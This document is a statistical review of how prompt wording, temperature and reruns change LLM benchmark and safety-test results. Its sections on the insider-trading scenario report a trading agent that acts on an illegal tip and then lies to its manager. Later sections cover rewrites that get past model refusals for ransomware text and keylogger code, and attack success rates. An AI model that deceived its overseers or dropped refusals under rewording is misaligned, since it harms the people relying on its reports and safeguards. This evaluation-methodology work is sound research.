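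The intervals come from a bootstrap over the six tests, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of tests, but not how much it would vary across reruns or other possible wordings. Six values are also very few for a bootstrap, and the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Ten of the 15 changes lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, though they were as different as adding a persona, putting extra spaces around punctuation, and paraphrasing the whole prompt. The three kinds of paraphrase scored within 1.1 points of one another, all about 5 points below the original. Padding barely lowered the score. A chance high score in the single run of the original prompt can't explain this pattern, because the padded versions were compared with the same run. If GPT-5 had memorised the questions, a paraphrase might remove that advantage, but adding a persona shouldn't. Something other than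 the wording may have differed between two batches of runs. Repeating the original prompt alongside each batch would have settled this. Without that check, the 5.7-point drop is weak evidence that paraphrasing harms GPT-5, but the drops of 9.3 points for typos and 8.3 for deleted stop words still stand out from the loss shared by most of the changes.

### Typos lower the score, paraphrases scatter it

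Typos lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points in all eight models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. In a further test on two smaller models, accuracy kept falling as the number of typos grew. This may be partly because a misspelt or split word reaches the model as different tokens, even though a human reader hardly notices the change. Paraphrases sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, mostly by small amounts. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising the language, so messier human rewordings could lower accuracy more.

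Paraphrases and typos need different statistical treatment. A paraphrase is one of many equally good ways to ask a question, so variation between paraphrases belongs in the between-wording variance. A typo makes the question harder to read and predictably lowers the score. A tester who expects users to make typos should measure accuracy on prompts with typos, because widening the interval equally on both sides of the clean score would leave the estimate too high.

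The choice of prompt population strongly affects the interval. Claude's average accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points over the original and the three kinds of paraphrase, but 2.1 points over all 16 versions. In the earlier example with 400 items, the standard error from items was 2.0 points. Combining this with the paraphrase figure leaves it at 2.0, and the naive interval keeps its 95% coverage. Combining it with the figure for all 16 versions raises it to 2.9, and the naive interval covers the average over such prompts only 82% of the time. Both standard deviations are rough, since they include any rerun noise, and averaging over six tests smooths out effects specific to one test.

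Combined changes can lower scores much more than single ones. When the team applied two changes in sequence to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell by up to about 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on the order of the changes.

### Rankings

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts a swap between two neighbours the same as a complete reshuffle. One such swap among six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94. When the prompts contained worked examples, the average correlation for each word-level change was between 0.93 and 0.97, so a typical change caused about one swap. Some swaps were almost inevitable. In the March 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B averaged 55.96% and 55.97% accuracy with worked examples, too close for any test to rank reliably. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt altered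 the rankings more, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74.

### Unreadable answers and broken code

The scoring method may partly explain these padding results. Hua and colleagues had found that scoring caused much of the sensitivity in other tests. In the March version, the commercial models had to reply with only a letter, and the team scored the open models by log-likelihood. In the October revision, models could reason first and then put their letter in a marked answer field, which a program extracts. Between the two versions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy without worked examples rose from 55% to 82%. Llama-3.1-8B's average loss from padding rose from 2.4 to 9.5 points, although the kinds of padding were the same.

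Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% when the prompt was in quotation marks and contained worked examples, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that was only confused should not do worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably had no letter where the scoring program looked for one. That is a failure for anyone whose software needs the letter, but the low score is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answer.

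In the program-writing test, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models had copied the altered spelling into their code, so a variable called "number" became "numbe r" and the program would not run. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the intended logic was often intact. But spacing affects meaning in a programming language, so these altered prompts arguably set a different task.

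On school mathematics, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20%, while Llama-3.3-70B lost less than 5 points. The team attributes Qwen's loss to unstable reasoning because its replies showed no obvious corruption. But the score could also have fallen because padding changed how the model wrote its final number, causing the scoring program to miss correct answers. A judge with the answer key could check the replies for such misses.

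### What more reasoning changed

To see whether reasoning helps, the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the six multiple-choice tests with and without a written chain of thought (step-by-step working before the answer). They applied three word-level changes: typos, deleted stop words, and extra spaces between words. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without the working, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy but reduced the drop by only about a seventh, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

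These drops are smaller than the 5.1 points that Claude lost on average under the same three changes in the main results. Here the team excluded any question for which the program couldn't extract an answer, which suggests that some of the larger drop came from replies the program couldn't read. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the main results weight each test equally, while this analysis pools all questions and so gives the longest tests the most weight.

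Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the changes don't spoil the reasoning itself. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the reasoning 2 to 3 points lower out of 100 on altered questions, and higher-rated reasoning more often led to a right answer. But GPT-5 was given the correct answers, so it may well have rated reasoning lower when the final answer was wrong, despite instructions to ignore whether the model was right. That would also produce the link between ratings and right answers.

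### A design that separates reruns from prompts

Repeating each prompt removes the ambiguity in a single-run design. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each model 100 times on each of ten prompts, for a total of 12,000 runs. An automated system scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the team also counted the ideas. They then treated a response's score as the sum of an overall mean, the effects of the model, the prompt and that particular combination of the two, and a rerun error, which they could estimate directly because they had 100 runs of every combination.

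| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Reruns | 11% | 34% |

These figures show that a single-run design can give a loose upper bound. With one run per prompt, the last three rows would merge into one prompt part. Reruns would make up 18% of that part for originality, but 69% for the number of ideas. GPT-5.1, for instance, listed an average of 216 ideas under the basic prompt, with a standard deviation of 132 between reruns. This experiment can't supply the correction that Brittlebench needs, because multiple-choice answers have far less room to vary than lists of ideas, and Haase and colleagues used each company's default settings, including its temperature.

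The 36% for originality doesn't measure sensitivity to wording either, because five of the ten prompts used a deliberate strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Only four made minor changes to the basic prompt. Average originality was 3.49 for the basic prompt, 3.48 for the version with typos throughout, and 3.89 for the creative persona. A reworded version scored 3.63 and a reordered one 3.59, but both also asked for inventive ideas more insistently than the basic prompt did, so they changed more than wording or order. Even with those two included, the variance among the basic prompt and its four minor variants was only about a seventh of the variance among all ten.

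Typos did no harm here, perhaps because the task requires only the gist of "Thnik of; all kindss of thing,s". The answer to an exam question, by contrast, can depend on one technical term or number.

### Whether high scores are also more stable

A model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) go further and claim a "scaling law" in which prompts with higher average scores are also more stable. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, mathematics and creative writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in ten ways, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered each prompt once, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across instructions, the standard deviation of each instruction's 11 scores accounted for 70% of the variance in their mean.

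Some of this link is arithmetic. If all 11 answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them fails and scores 35, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 16. Occasional failures on difficult instructions would produce this pattern even if the wording had no effect. With one answer per prompt, a random failure can't be distinguished from one that the wording caused.

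The rewrites also changed more than the surface wording. Of every ten, two made the instruction vaguer and two buried it in irrelevant material. The judge received only the original instruction, so it could give a low score to an answer that followed the vaguer version. The judge's prompt also required different scores for even subtle differences in quality, which increases the standard deviation in every group.

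Xie and colleagues also tested an intervention, which is better evidence about cause and effect. They built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt, and tried it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task. For programming, the judge's average score rose from 77 to 83 and the standard deviation fell from 13 to 8. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9 to 4, but the average score also fell, from 79 to 73. Answers to health questions also became more stable and slightly worse. More specific instructions seem to make answers vary less, but they don't always raise the score.

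## An insider-trading scenario told in many wordings

In the exam-style tests, rewording a question usually changed a recent model's average score by a few points. Violation rates in staged scenarios can vary much more. The Aithos Foundation, a group that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, rewrote a well-known insider-trading scenario in dozens of ways, and one open model's violation rate ranged from about zero to almost 90%.

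### The scenario and its uses

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of the AI safety company Apollo Research wrote the scenario for *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 plays Alpha, an agent that manages investments for WhiteStone Inc, a fictional firm in financial trouble. A colleague, Sally, gives Alpha a tip about a surprise merger that will sharply raise Linear Group's share price. She adds that management would be unhappy to discover that they had acted on insider information.

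*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes Apollo's demonstration of the scenario at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. Alpha first decides that the trade is too risky. The user repeats the tip, warns that the firm may not survive an industry downturn, and writes "We're all counting on you". Alpha then buys the shares. It tells its manager, Amy, that it acted on market information and internal discussion, and it lies when she asks directly what it knew, although the prompt contains no instruction to lie.

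The scenario is convenient for testing because the text is fixed up to the moment of decision, so every run starts from the same information, and because the violation is a definite act that a judge can easily recognise. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reused the scenario with a judge model in *When Agents Collude* (2026), and a human annotator who checked 700 runs agreed with the judge on all of them. Marking errors, which explained much of the sensitivity in exam scores, are therefore a less likely explanation for variation in this scenario.

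The result has also been cited outside AI research. In *Artificial Insider*, a note in a criminal law journal, Manabat (2026) calls it startling and uses it to argue that financial firms need insider-trading policies written for AI systems. But in a forum post announcing *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of Italy paper, one of its authors recalls failed attempts to replicate the insider trading before the team succeeded. The paper itself uses a different dilemma, in which the head of a financial firm can misuse customers' money to save the firm, and systematically varies the incentives.

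Incentives ought to affect the violation rate. Onyame and colleagues ran seven open models 100 times in each of 20 combinations of system prompt and pressure. When a single agent faced the threat of shutdown and deletion, the average violation rate was 10% with a system prompt to act lawfully, 32% with a neutral one, 46% with one that put profit first, and 77% with one that permitted unethical means. Averaged over system prompts, the rate was 22% when the stated risk of detection was high and 45% when it was low.

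Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a similar sensitivity in the original study is evidence that the behaviour depends on the role and objective in the prompt, and that the study doesn't show a deceptive aim originating in the model. That dispute is about how to interpret a violation. Measurement should test whether the violation rate also depends on details that shouldn't affect the decision.

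### Thirty-six variants

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tested this for Aithos. They made nine sets of four variants and compared each set with the published text. Some variants changed the name of the agent, the manager, the firm or the shares. Others changed the punctuation and formatting, changed the sentence structure and wording, or rewrote the whole scenario. They ran each variant 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7.

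*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, the longer forum version, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B "categorically refused" to trade on the tip. The summary on the foundation's site describes their rates of doing so as "near-zero". If the 36 wordings are a random sample, refusing under all of them is still compatible with violations under up to about 8% of other wordings.

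The other four models were Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The first three went from 0% under some wordings to at least 70% under others, and Llama had the largest spread, at 88.7 points. Changes in wording and formatting had statistically significant effects on all four models, and all nine sets had significant effects on Llama and DeepSeek.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn also measured the published text six times, with 300 runs each time, and found a much smaller spread, as expected from chance alone. A rate of 80% measured over 300 runs has a standard error of 2.3 points, and six such measurements typically span about 6 points. Even 37 measurements that differed only by chance would typically span no more than about 12 points, so chance can't explain a spread of 88.7 points.

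These figures are for one temperature. In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (2025), Henselmans and Prinzhorn ran the published text at several temperatures. The violation rates of DeepSeek and Qwen rose from about 3–5% at temperature zero to 30–50% at 0.7, while Mistral's fell as the temperature rose. Repeated measurements at temperature zero varied by 3–10%. According to Shkolnikov, Scheurer and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, so no single setting is standard for the scenario.

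Rewording the sentences generally had a larger effect than changing names or formatting. Henselmans and Prinzhorn acknowledge that this is partly because rewording changes more of the text. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the variant makes no difference to the violation rate and 1 when it fully determines the outcome. They call any value above 0.29 strong, but with only two outcomes (violation or not), the usual threshold is 0.5. Llama's results under four company names give a V of 0.38, which is strong on their scale and moderate on the usual one.

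### What four company names can support

Those four results are the most useful part of the study because only the name of Alpha's employer changed between them. Llama's violation rate was 77.3% with WhiteStone Inc (the published name), 53.0% with Granite Capital, 43.0% with Meridian Partners and 88.3% with Phoenix Asset Management.

The average is 65.4%. A tester who pooled all 1,200 runs as if they were independent would report

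$$65.4 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{65.4 \times 34.6}{1200}} = 65.4 \pm 2.7$$

This interval is about right for the average over these four names. For the average over all the names that a tester might have chosen, the sample consists of four names, however many runs each one gets. The standard deviation of the four rates is 21 points, so the interval is

$$65.4 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{21}{\sqrt{4}} = 65.4 \pm 33$$

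The multiplier 3.18 comes from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of names. It replaces 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from four values is very uncertain. The new interval is 12 times as wide as the pooled one.

The prediction interval for a fifth name is wider still:

$$65.4 \pm 3.18 \times 21 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 65.4 \pm 75$$

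The range extends from −9% to 140%, but a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The formula treats a 20-point shift as equally likely from any starting rate and in either direction, but a rate of 88% can rise by at most 12 points.

The calculation therefore belongs on the log-odds scale. The odds of a violation are the rate *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

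A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. This more plausibly describes how changing a name might affect a model that already violates almost every time.

The four rates have log-odds of 1.23, 0.12, −0.28 and 2.02, with a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The interval for the mean is 0.77 ± 1.67, or −0.90 to 2.44, which converts to rates of 29% to 92%. The interval for a fifth name is 0.77 ± 3.74, which converts to 5% to 99%.

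| What the interval is for | Scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with WhiteStone Inc only | percentage | 73% to 82% |
| Average over these four names | percentage | 63% to 68% |
| Average over all such names | percentage | 32% to 99% |
| Rate with a typical name | log-odds | 29% to 92% |
| Rate with a fifth name | percentage | −9% to 140% |
| Rate with a fifth name | log-odds | 5% to 99% |

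The fourth row estimates a slightly different quantity from the third, because averaging log-odds and converting back gives the rate at the average log-odds, which is not quite the average rate. The log-odds scale also fails for a wording with no violations, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The usual remedies are to add half a run to each of the two counts or to fit a mixed model like the one the NIST team used.

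An interval from 5% to 99% rules out almost nothing. More runs with the same four names would hardly narrow it, because at 300 runs per name, rerun noise makes up only about 1.5% of the variance between the four rates. If other names vary as much as these do, spreading the same 1,200 runs over 40 names, with 30 runs each, would estimate the average to within about 7 points instead of 33.

Because the sample is so small, the result is also sensitive to each name. Every set contained the published text and four variants, so there should be a fifth name whose rate is not among the four. Its rate is presumably between 43.0% and 88.3%, because Henselmans and Prinzhorn report a 45-point spread across company names. If it were 65%, the interval for the average over names would shrink from ±33 points to ±23. The names also aren't a random sample, because one came from the published scenario and the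 researchers picked the rest.

### Two hundred longer and shorter versions

All four models that violated did so more often on the published text than on the average variant. Henselmans and Prinzhorn had half expected the opposite, since developers might have trained their models to refuse such a well-known test.

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* followed this up with 200 new variants, of which 50 were much shorter than the published text, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model received every version 100 times. Aithos sorts the results into four patterns, though the two models in the fourth behaved differently from each other.

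| Models | Much shorter | Similar length | Published text | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | lower | in between | same as others of its length | higher |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | lower | high | high | lower |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | about 31% | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | about 1% | high and variable | above 85% | see below |

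Aithos contradicts itself about Llama 3.3 on the much longer versions. It reports near-perfect refusal in one passage but high and widely varying violation rates in two others. If the high rates are correct, Llama 3.3 fails on all but the very short versions, which would not fit the foundation's description of the model's failures as a narrow blind spot around the published text.

The two studies also give different rates for what appears to be the same prompt. The rate was 77.3% for Llama with WhiteStone Inc in the first study and above 85% for the published text in the second. With 300 runs in one and 100 in the other, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance or to a change in the service that ran the model.

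### Why the published text has a high rate

Aithos suspects that the published text leaked into the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose developers collected that data after November 2023. A model that has read about an AI trader breaking the law might continue the story the same way when given the same opening. Scheurer and colleagues had added a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter a document out of their training data. But the marker only works for files that contain it, and news articles such as Hogg's retell the plot.

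Several results count against this as the main explanation. Claude Haiku 3 also had its highest rates near the published text, although Aithos believes the model never had access to it. That isn't certain, because some of the training dates are community estimates. In Qwen 3, rewritten versions of similar length had about the same violation rate as the original, so the exact words don't seem to matter much. If a model had learned the plot instead of the words, the much longer versions should trigger the effect too. And if familiar text were the trigger for Llama, changing the firm's name should weaken the effect. Two of the new names did lower the rate, but Phoenix Asset Management raised it by 11 points, more than three standard errors.

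Length alone explains the results for only some of the models. Llama 2's rate rose steadily with length, whereas Qwen 3 refused almost every time at both extremes. Length is also hard to separate from content, because making a text much shorter means leaving something out. A short version may lose the looming bankruptcy, the repeated tip or the appeal to save the firm, and Onyame and colleagues found that pressure of this kind can strongly affect the rate. Lost details therefore seem the most likely reason for Llama's 1% rate on the short versions. Changes in content explain Qwen 3's low rate on the long versions less well, unless the added text made the prohibition clearer or the pressure weaker.

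Another possible explanation is selection, which requires no leak and no special role for length. Researchers who build a scenario of this kind often adjust it until a model misbehaves, then publish the version that worked. If Scheurer and colleagues did so, their wording would produce violations unusually often, and most rewrites would lower the rate. Aithos suggests something similar for the older models when it says the text may be near a local optimum for eliciting violations. Selection would also fit the Bank of Italy team's early difficulties in replicating the result, although those could have had other causes.

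A leak or a selected wording makes the published text atypical, so its violation rate is a biased estimate of the average over wordings. As with typos, a wider interval doesn't remove the bias. The bias can also go the other way, because a developer who trains a model to refuse a published test prompt will lower the rate on that prompt, perhaps without changing what the model does in similar situations. A tester can check for bias in either direction by adding variants that have never been public and comparing the rates.

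Aithos keeps its variants private for this reason, but shares them on request. Because the variants aren't published, readers of the two posts can't judge whether they pose the same dilemma.

### Whether a variant still poses the same dilemma

Henselmans and Prinzhorn did publish one excerpt from a full rewrite, which makes a limited check possible.

| Detail | Published text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
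| Market | down 0.2% | down 0.3% |
| Loss on the shares | 7% | 8% |
| Source of the tip | "a reliable source" | "a contact" |
| News | surprise merger announcement for Linear Group | Vertex Holdings will announce a major acquisition |
| Expected effect | "will skyrocket" | "should jump significantly" |
| Agent's name | Alpha | Gekko |

The changed numbers should not matter, since no sensible trader would break the law over a loss of 8% but not one of 7%. Other changes could matter. A tip from "a contact" is weaker than one from a reliable source, and the promised gain is smaller. The rewrite also appears to make Vertex the buyer in the deal, and a buyer's shares often fall on such news, so an informed trader would value the tip less. The agent's new name, Gordon Gekko, may make insider trading more likely, because it is the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*.

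Two versions of a rule-breaking test are wording variants only if the gain, the pressure, the risk of discovery and the strength of the tip are the same in both. Having the same correct answer makes two exam questions equivalent, but it is not enough here because the temptation can still differ. Aithos counts its 200 variants as equivalent because they "describe the same prohibited activity". That is also true of the 20 combinations that Onyame and colleagues tested, although the temptation varied as the instructions ranged from lawful to ruthless. In the study by Onyame and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B broke the rules in 27% of runs when it acted alone, far below its rate on the published text in either Aithos study.

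By this standard, Llama's spread of 88.7 points overstates its sensitivity to surface wording, since some of the rewrites probably changed the incentives. The 45-point spread between company names is much harder to attribute to a change in meaning, though names do have associations. A phoenix rises from its own ashes, so in a story about a failing firm the name may make a desperate rescue seem more fitting. Testing a few dozen names could show whether such associations matter, but four are too few.

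The evidence is also narrow because both Aithos studies are blog posts about one scenario, and the models with large spreads are open ones from 2024 and 2025. With only one scenario, we can't tell whether a name like Phoenix Asset Management makes Llama more willing to break rules in general or only in this story. In the variance formula, a general effect belongs to the between-wording variance and a scenario-specific effect to the item-by-wording term. If a tester used one company name throughout a set of 100 scenarios, a standard deviation of 21 points between names would add a standard error of 21 points if the effect were general, but only 2.1 if it were scenario-specific.

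## Refusal, honesty and sycophancy tests: wording effects against random reruns

The insider-trading scenario had 300 runs per wording, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the largest differences. Most safety tests send each prompt once or a few times, so a refusal that disappears under a new wording might also have disappeared if the original prompt had been run again. To separate the two causes, a tester has to know how often the answer changes across reruns of the same prompt.

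### Refusals that change while the prompt stays the same

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this with 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the software's random draws) at each of four temperatures between zero and one. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

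Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its 20 answers with the most common label. One request for copyrighted text received 11 partial compliances, 7 full compliances and 2 refusals, so its index is 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, 7% to 12% of the requests were unstable, and 18% to 28% received at least two different labels.

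This flip rate depends on the number of runs. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance of at least one compliance is 64% in 20 runs and 23% in five. The 20 runs also use different temperatures, so the flip rate combines random variation with the effect of temperature. With five seeds at a single temperature, 5% to 12% of requests flipped at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature one.

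Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled the answers to 9 of those requests inconsistently. If it was equally inconsistent on the rest, judge noise alone would flip about 51 of the 876 requests, compared with the 81 flips Larsen counted for this model at that temperature. For Llama 3.1, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical answers.

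The measured rate of full compliance also depended on the judge. Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 5.6% of them as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%.

### What three runs can settle

Larsen then simulated smaller tests on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by drawing some of the 20 labels for each request and checking whether their majority matched the majority of all 20. One run matched 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. Among runs at the same temperature, one run matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. The last two figures slightly overstate agreement because the single run is one of the five. Larsen recommends running each request at least three times, or once at temperature zero and more times as temperature rises.

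Three runs are usually enough to identify what a model does most of the time, but they are a poor way to measure a small failure rate. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time. The majority of three runs will be wrong about its usual answer in only 0.7% of tests, but in 86% of tests all three runs will be refusals and the tester will see no failures. If users then send the request 10,000 times, the model will comply about 500 times. Taking the majority also discards most of the failures that do appear, so a tester who wants a rate should average the labels instead.

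One run of each of the 876 requests is enough for an unbiased estimate of that average compliance rate at that temperature, because rare compliances show up on some requests and are missed on others. At the 5.9% rate Larsen found for Llama, the standard error is 0.8 points. A single run may misclassify 7.5% of the requests, but the error in the overall rate will be much smaller. Reruns matter most for claims about a particular request.

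Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested 90 risky requests on four models at temperature zero, comparing 3 runs per request with 100. For every model, fewer requests passed all 100 runs than passed all 3, largely because more runs give each request more chances to fail. A request with a 2% failure rate will pass 3 runs 94% of the time but 100 runs only 13% of the time, so the number of failure-free requests depends heavily on the number of runs.

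Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per request. That is still too few runs for rare failures, since 50 runs of the request with a 2% failure rate would show none 36% of the time. The rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Broadwater included incoherent text, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers at temperature zero.

### Refusals under new wordings

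Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, began with requests that OpenAI's models had refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, and rewrote each one in 25 ways. The models refused about 95% of the rewrites. However, 32% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 28% of those to GPT-4o had at least one rewrite that obtained partial or full compliance. The flip rate depended strongly on what the request was for:

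| Requested output | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Text for ransomware | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The style of rewriting had a much weaker effect, with a Cramér's V below 0.1 for both models.

Heverin ran each rewrite once and had no rerun baseline, so the flips include rerun noise, as in the Brittlebench experiment. In Larsen's experiment, 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 flipped at least once with no change in wording, according to one of the two judges. The match with the GPT-4.1 figure is a coincidence, since the models and requests differ, but Larsen's result shows that random draws can produce a figure of this size. Heverin also chose only requests that the models had already refused, so any change had to be towards compliance, as it would have been if the original requests were rerun.

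Even with a baseline, counting flips is a weak test. Suppose a model complies at a rate *p*<sub>1</sub> under the original wording and *p*<sub>2</sub> under a rewrite. Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the tester runs each wording once instead, the chance of disagreement exceeds the average for reruns by

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1-p_2)^2$$

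If two wordings have rates of 10% and 30%, their answers disagree 34% of the time, and reruns of the same wording disagree 30% of the time on average. A 20-point wording effect therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate. The effect is easier to detect by running each wording many times and comparing the two rates.

The difference between kinds of request is better supported, since it remained after Heverin accounted for the 25 rewrites of each request being related. But this difference is variation between items, which a naive interval already counts if the test includes enough requests of each kind. Some rewrites also asked for less detail or a more general account, and a model that answers a milder request hasn't necessarily become less consistent.

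*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) tested larger changes, using 520 harmful requests and seven small open models. It switched whole parts of the prompt on or off: a system prompt asking for caution, a template for the reply, and the attack itself. Under one type of attack, removing the cautious system prompt raised the success rate from 22% to 31% against Llama 2 and from 1.5% to 6.5% against Llama 3. It made no significant difference for one version of the Zephyr model. Removing the reply template cut the success rate against another version of Zephyr from 96% to zero.

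These results show how much the parts of a prompt matter, but not how sensitive models are to wording. They also seem to include an accidental rerun baseline, because what appears to be the same Llama 2 set-up has success rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in three comparisons. A rate of 23% over 520 requests has a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance could easily explain these differences but is much less likely to explain the rise of 9 points.

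### What four runs per wording can detect

A team with a small budget might test 14 models on 26 rewordings of an honesty prompt, running the original 20 times and each rewording four times. If the true violation rate under a rewording is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4}} = 0.25$$

or 25 percentage points. The standard error for the original is 11 points, and for the difference between the two it is 27.

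This design can't show that any single rewording matters if the original rate is near 50%. Suppose the model violates in 10 of the 20 original runs and in all four runs of the rewording. This is the largest increase the team could observe, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the original rate is near zero, four runs can easily miss a small increase. If a rewording raises the rate from 0% to 10%, four runs will show no violation 66% of the time.

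The team would also make 364 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and rewording. At the 5% level, up to about 18 could look significant even if wording had no effect. The same rewording would probably seem to help some models and harm others, and it would be hard to see whether more capable models were less sensitive to wording. Pooling the 14 models gives 56 runs per rewording and a standard error of at most 6.7 points, but this only helps to find effects that the models share.

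A team can also mistake noise for a wording effect when it compares the average change under rewording with the average change between reruns. If the true rate is 50% and wording has no effect, the rate from four runs of a reworded prompt will differ from the 20-run baseline by about 22 points on average. Two ten-run halves of the baseline will differ by only about 18 points. Rewording would then seem to have an effect just because each reworded prompt had fewer runs. The comparison is fair only if both averages come from groups of the same sizes.

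A better approach is to estimate the between-wording variance directly. Let *s*² be the variance of the measured rates over the wordings, *R* the number of runs per wording, and *p̂<sub>j</sub>* the measured rate for wording *j*. Then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2 - \text{mean}_j\left[\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{R-1}\right]$$

The part in brackets estimates how much variance reruns alone would produce. Suppose five wordings with ten runs each give 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4 violations. The rates range from 20% to 60%, but this is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because reruns alone should contribute about 244 of the variance of 250 squared percentage points. The remaining 6 gives a standard deviation between wordings of about 2.4 points, which is very uncertain with only five wordings. If the same five rates came from 100 runs each, reruns would contribute only about 22, and the standard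 deviation between wordings would be about 15 points.

This method can detect an overall wording effect even when no single rewording stands out. Suppose the true standard deviation between wordings is 10 points, around an average rate of 50%. With four runs per wording, the expected variance of the measured rates would be 700, compared with 625 if wording had no effect. For one model with 26 rewordings, the estimated variance is uncertain by about 180, so the increase would be too small to detect. If all 14 models were equally sensitive, pooling them would reduce the uncertainty to about 47, and the increase would start to become detectable. With 40 runs per wording, one model would be enough to detect the effect.

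Having too few requests limits a test in a similar way. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) identifies small data sets as a major source of noise. Commonly used data sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some published experiments used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

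The uncertainty is larger for a comparison. If two wordings have rates near 50% and the tester gives each one its own set of requests, the true difference must be about this large for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it:

| Requests per wording | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 31 points |
| 150 | 16 points |
| 500 | 9 points |

Using the same requests for both wordings makes a wording effect easier to detect, as it does when comparing two models. But a small test can still easily miss an effect of 5 points, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

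Beyer and colleagues also varied technical details that papers often leave out, such as the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) and the number format. They ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt, and was 47% without one.

### One scaffold, opposite effects on sycophancy

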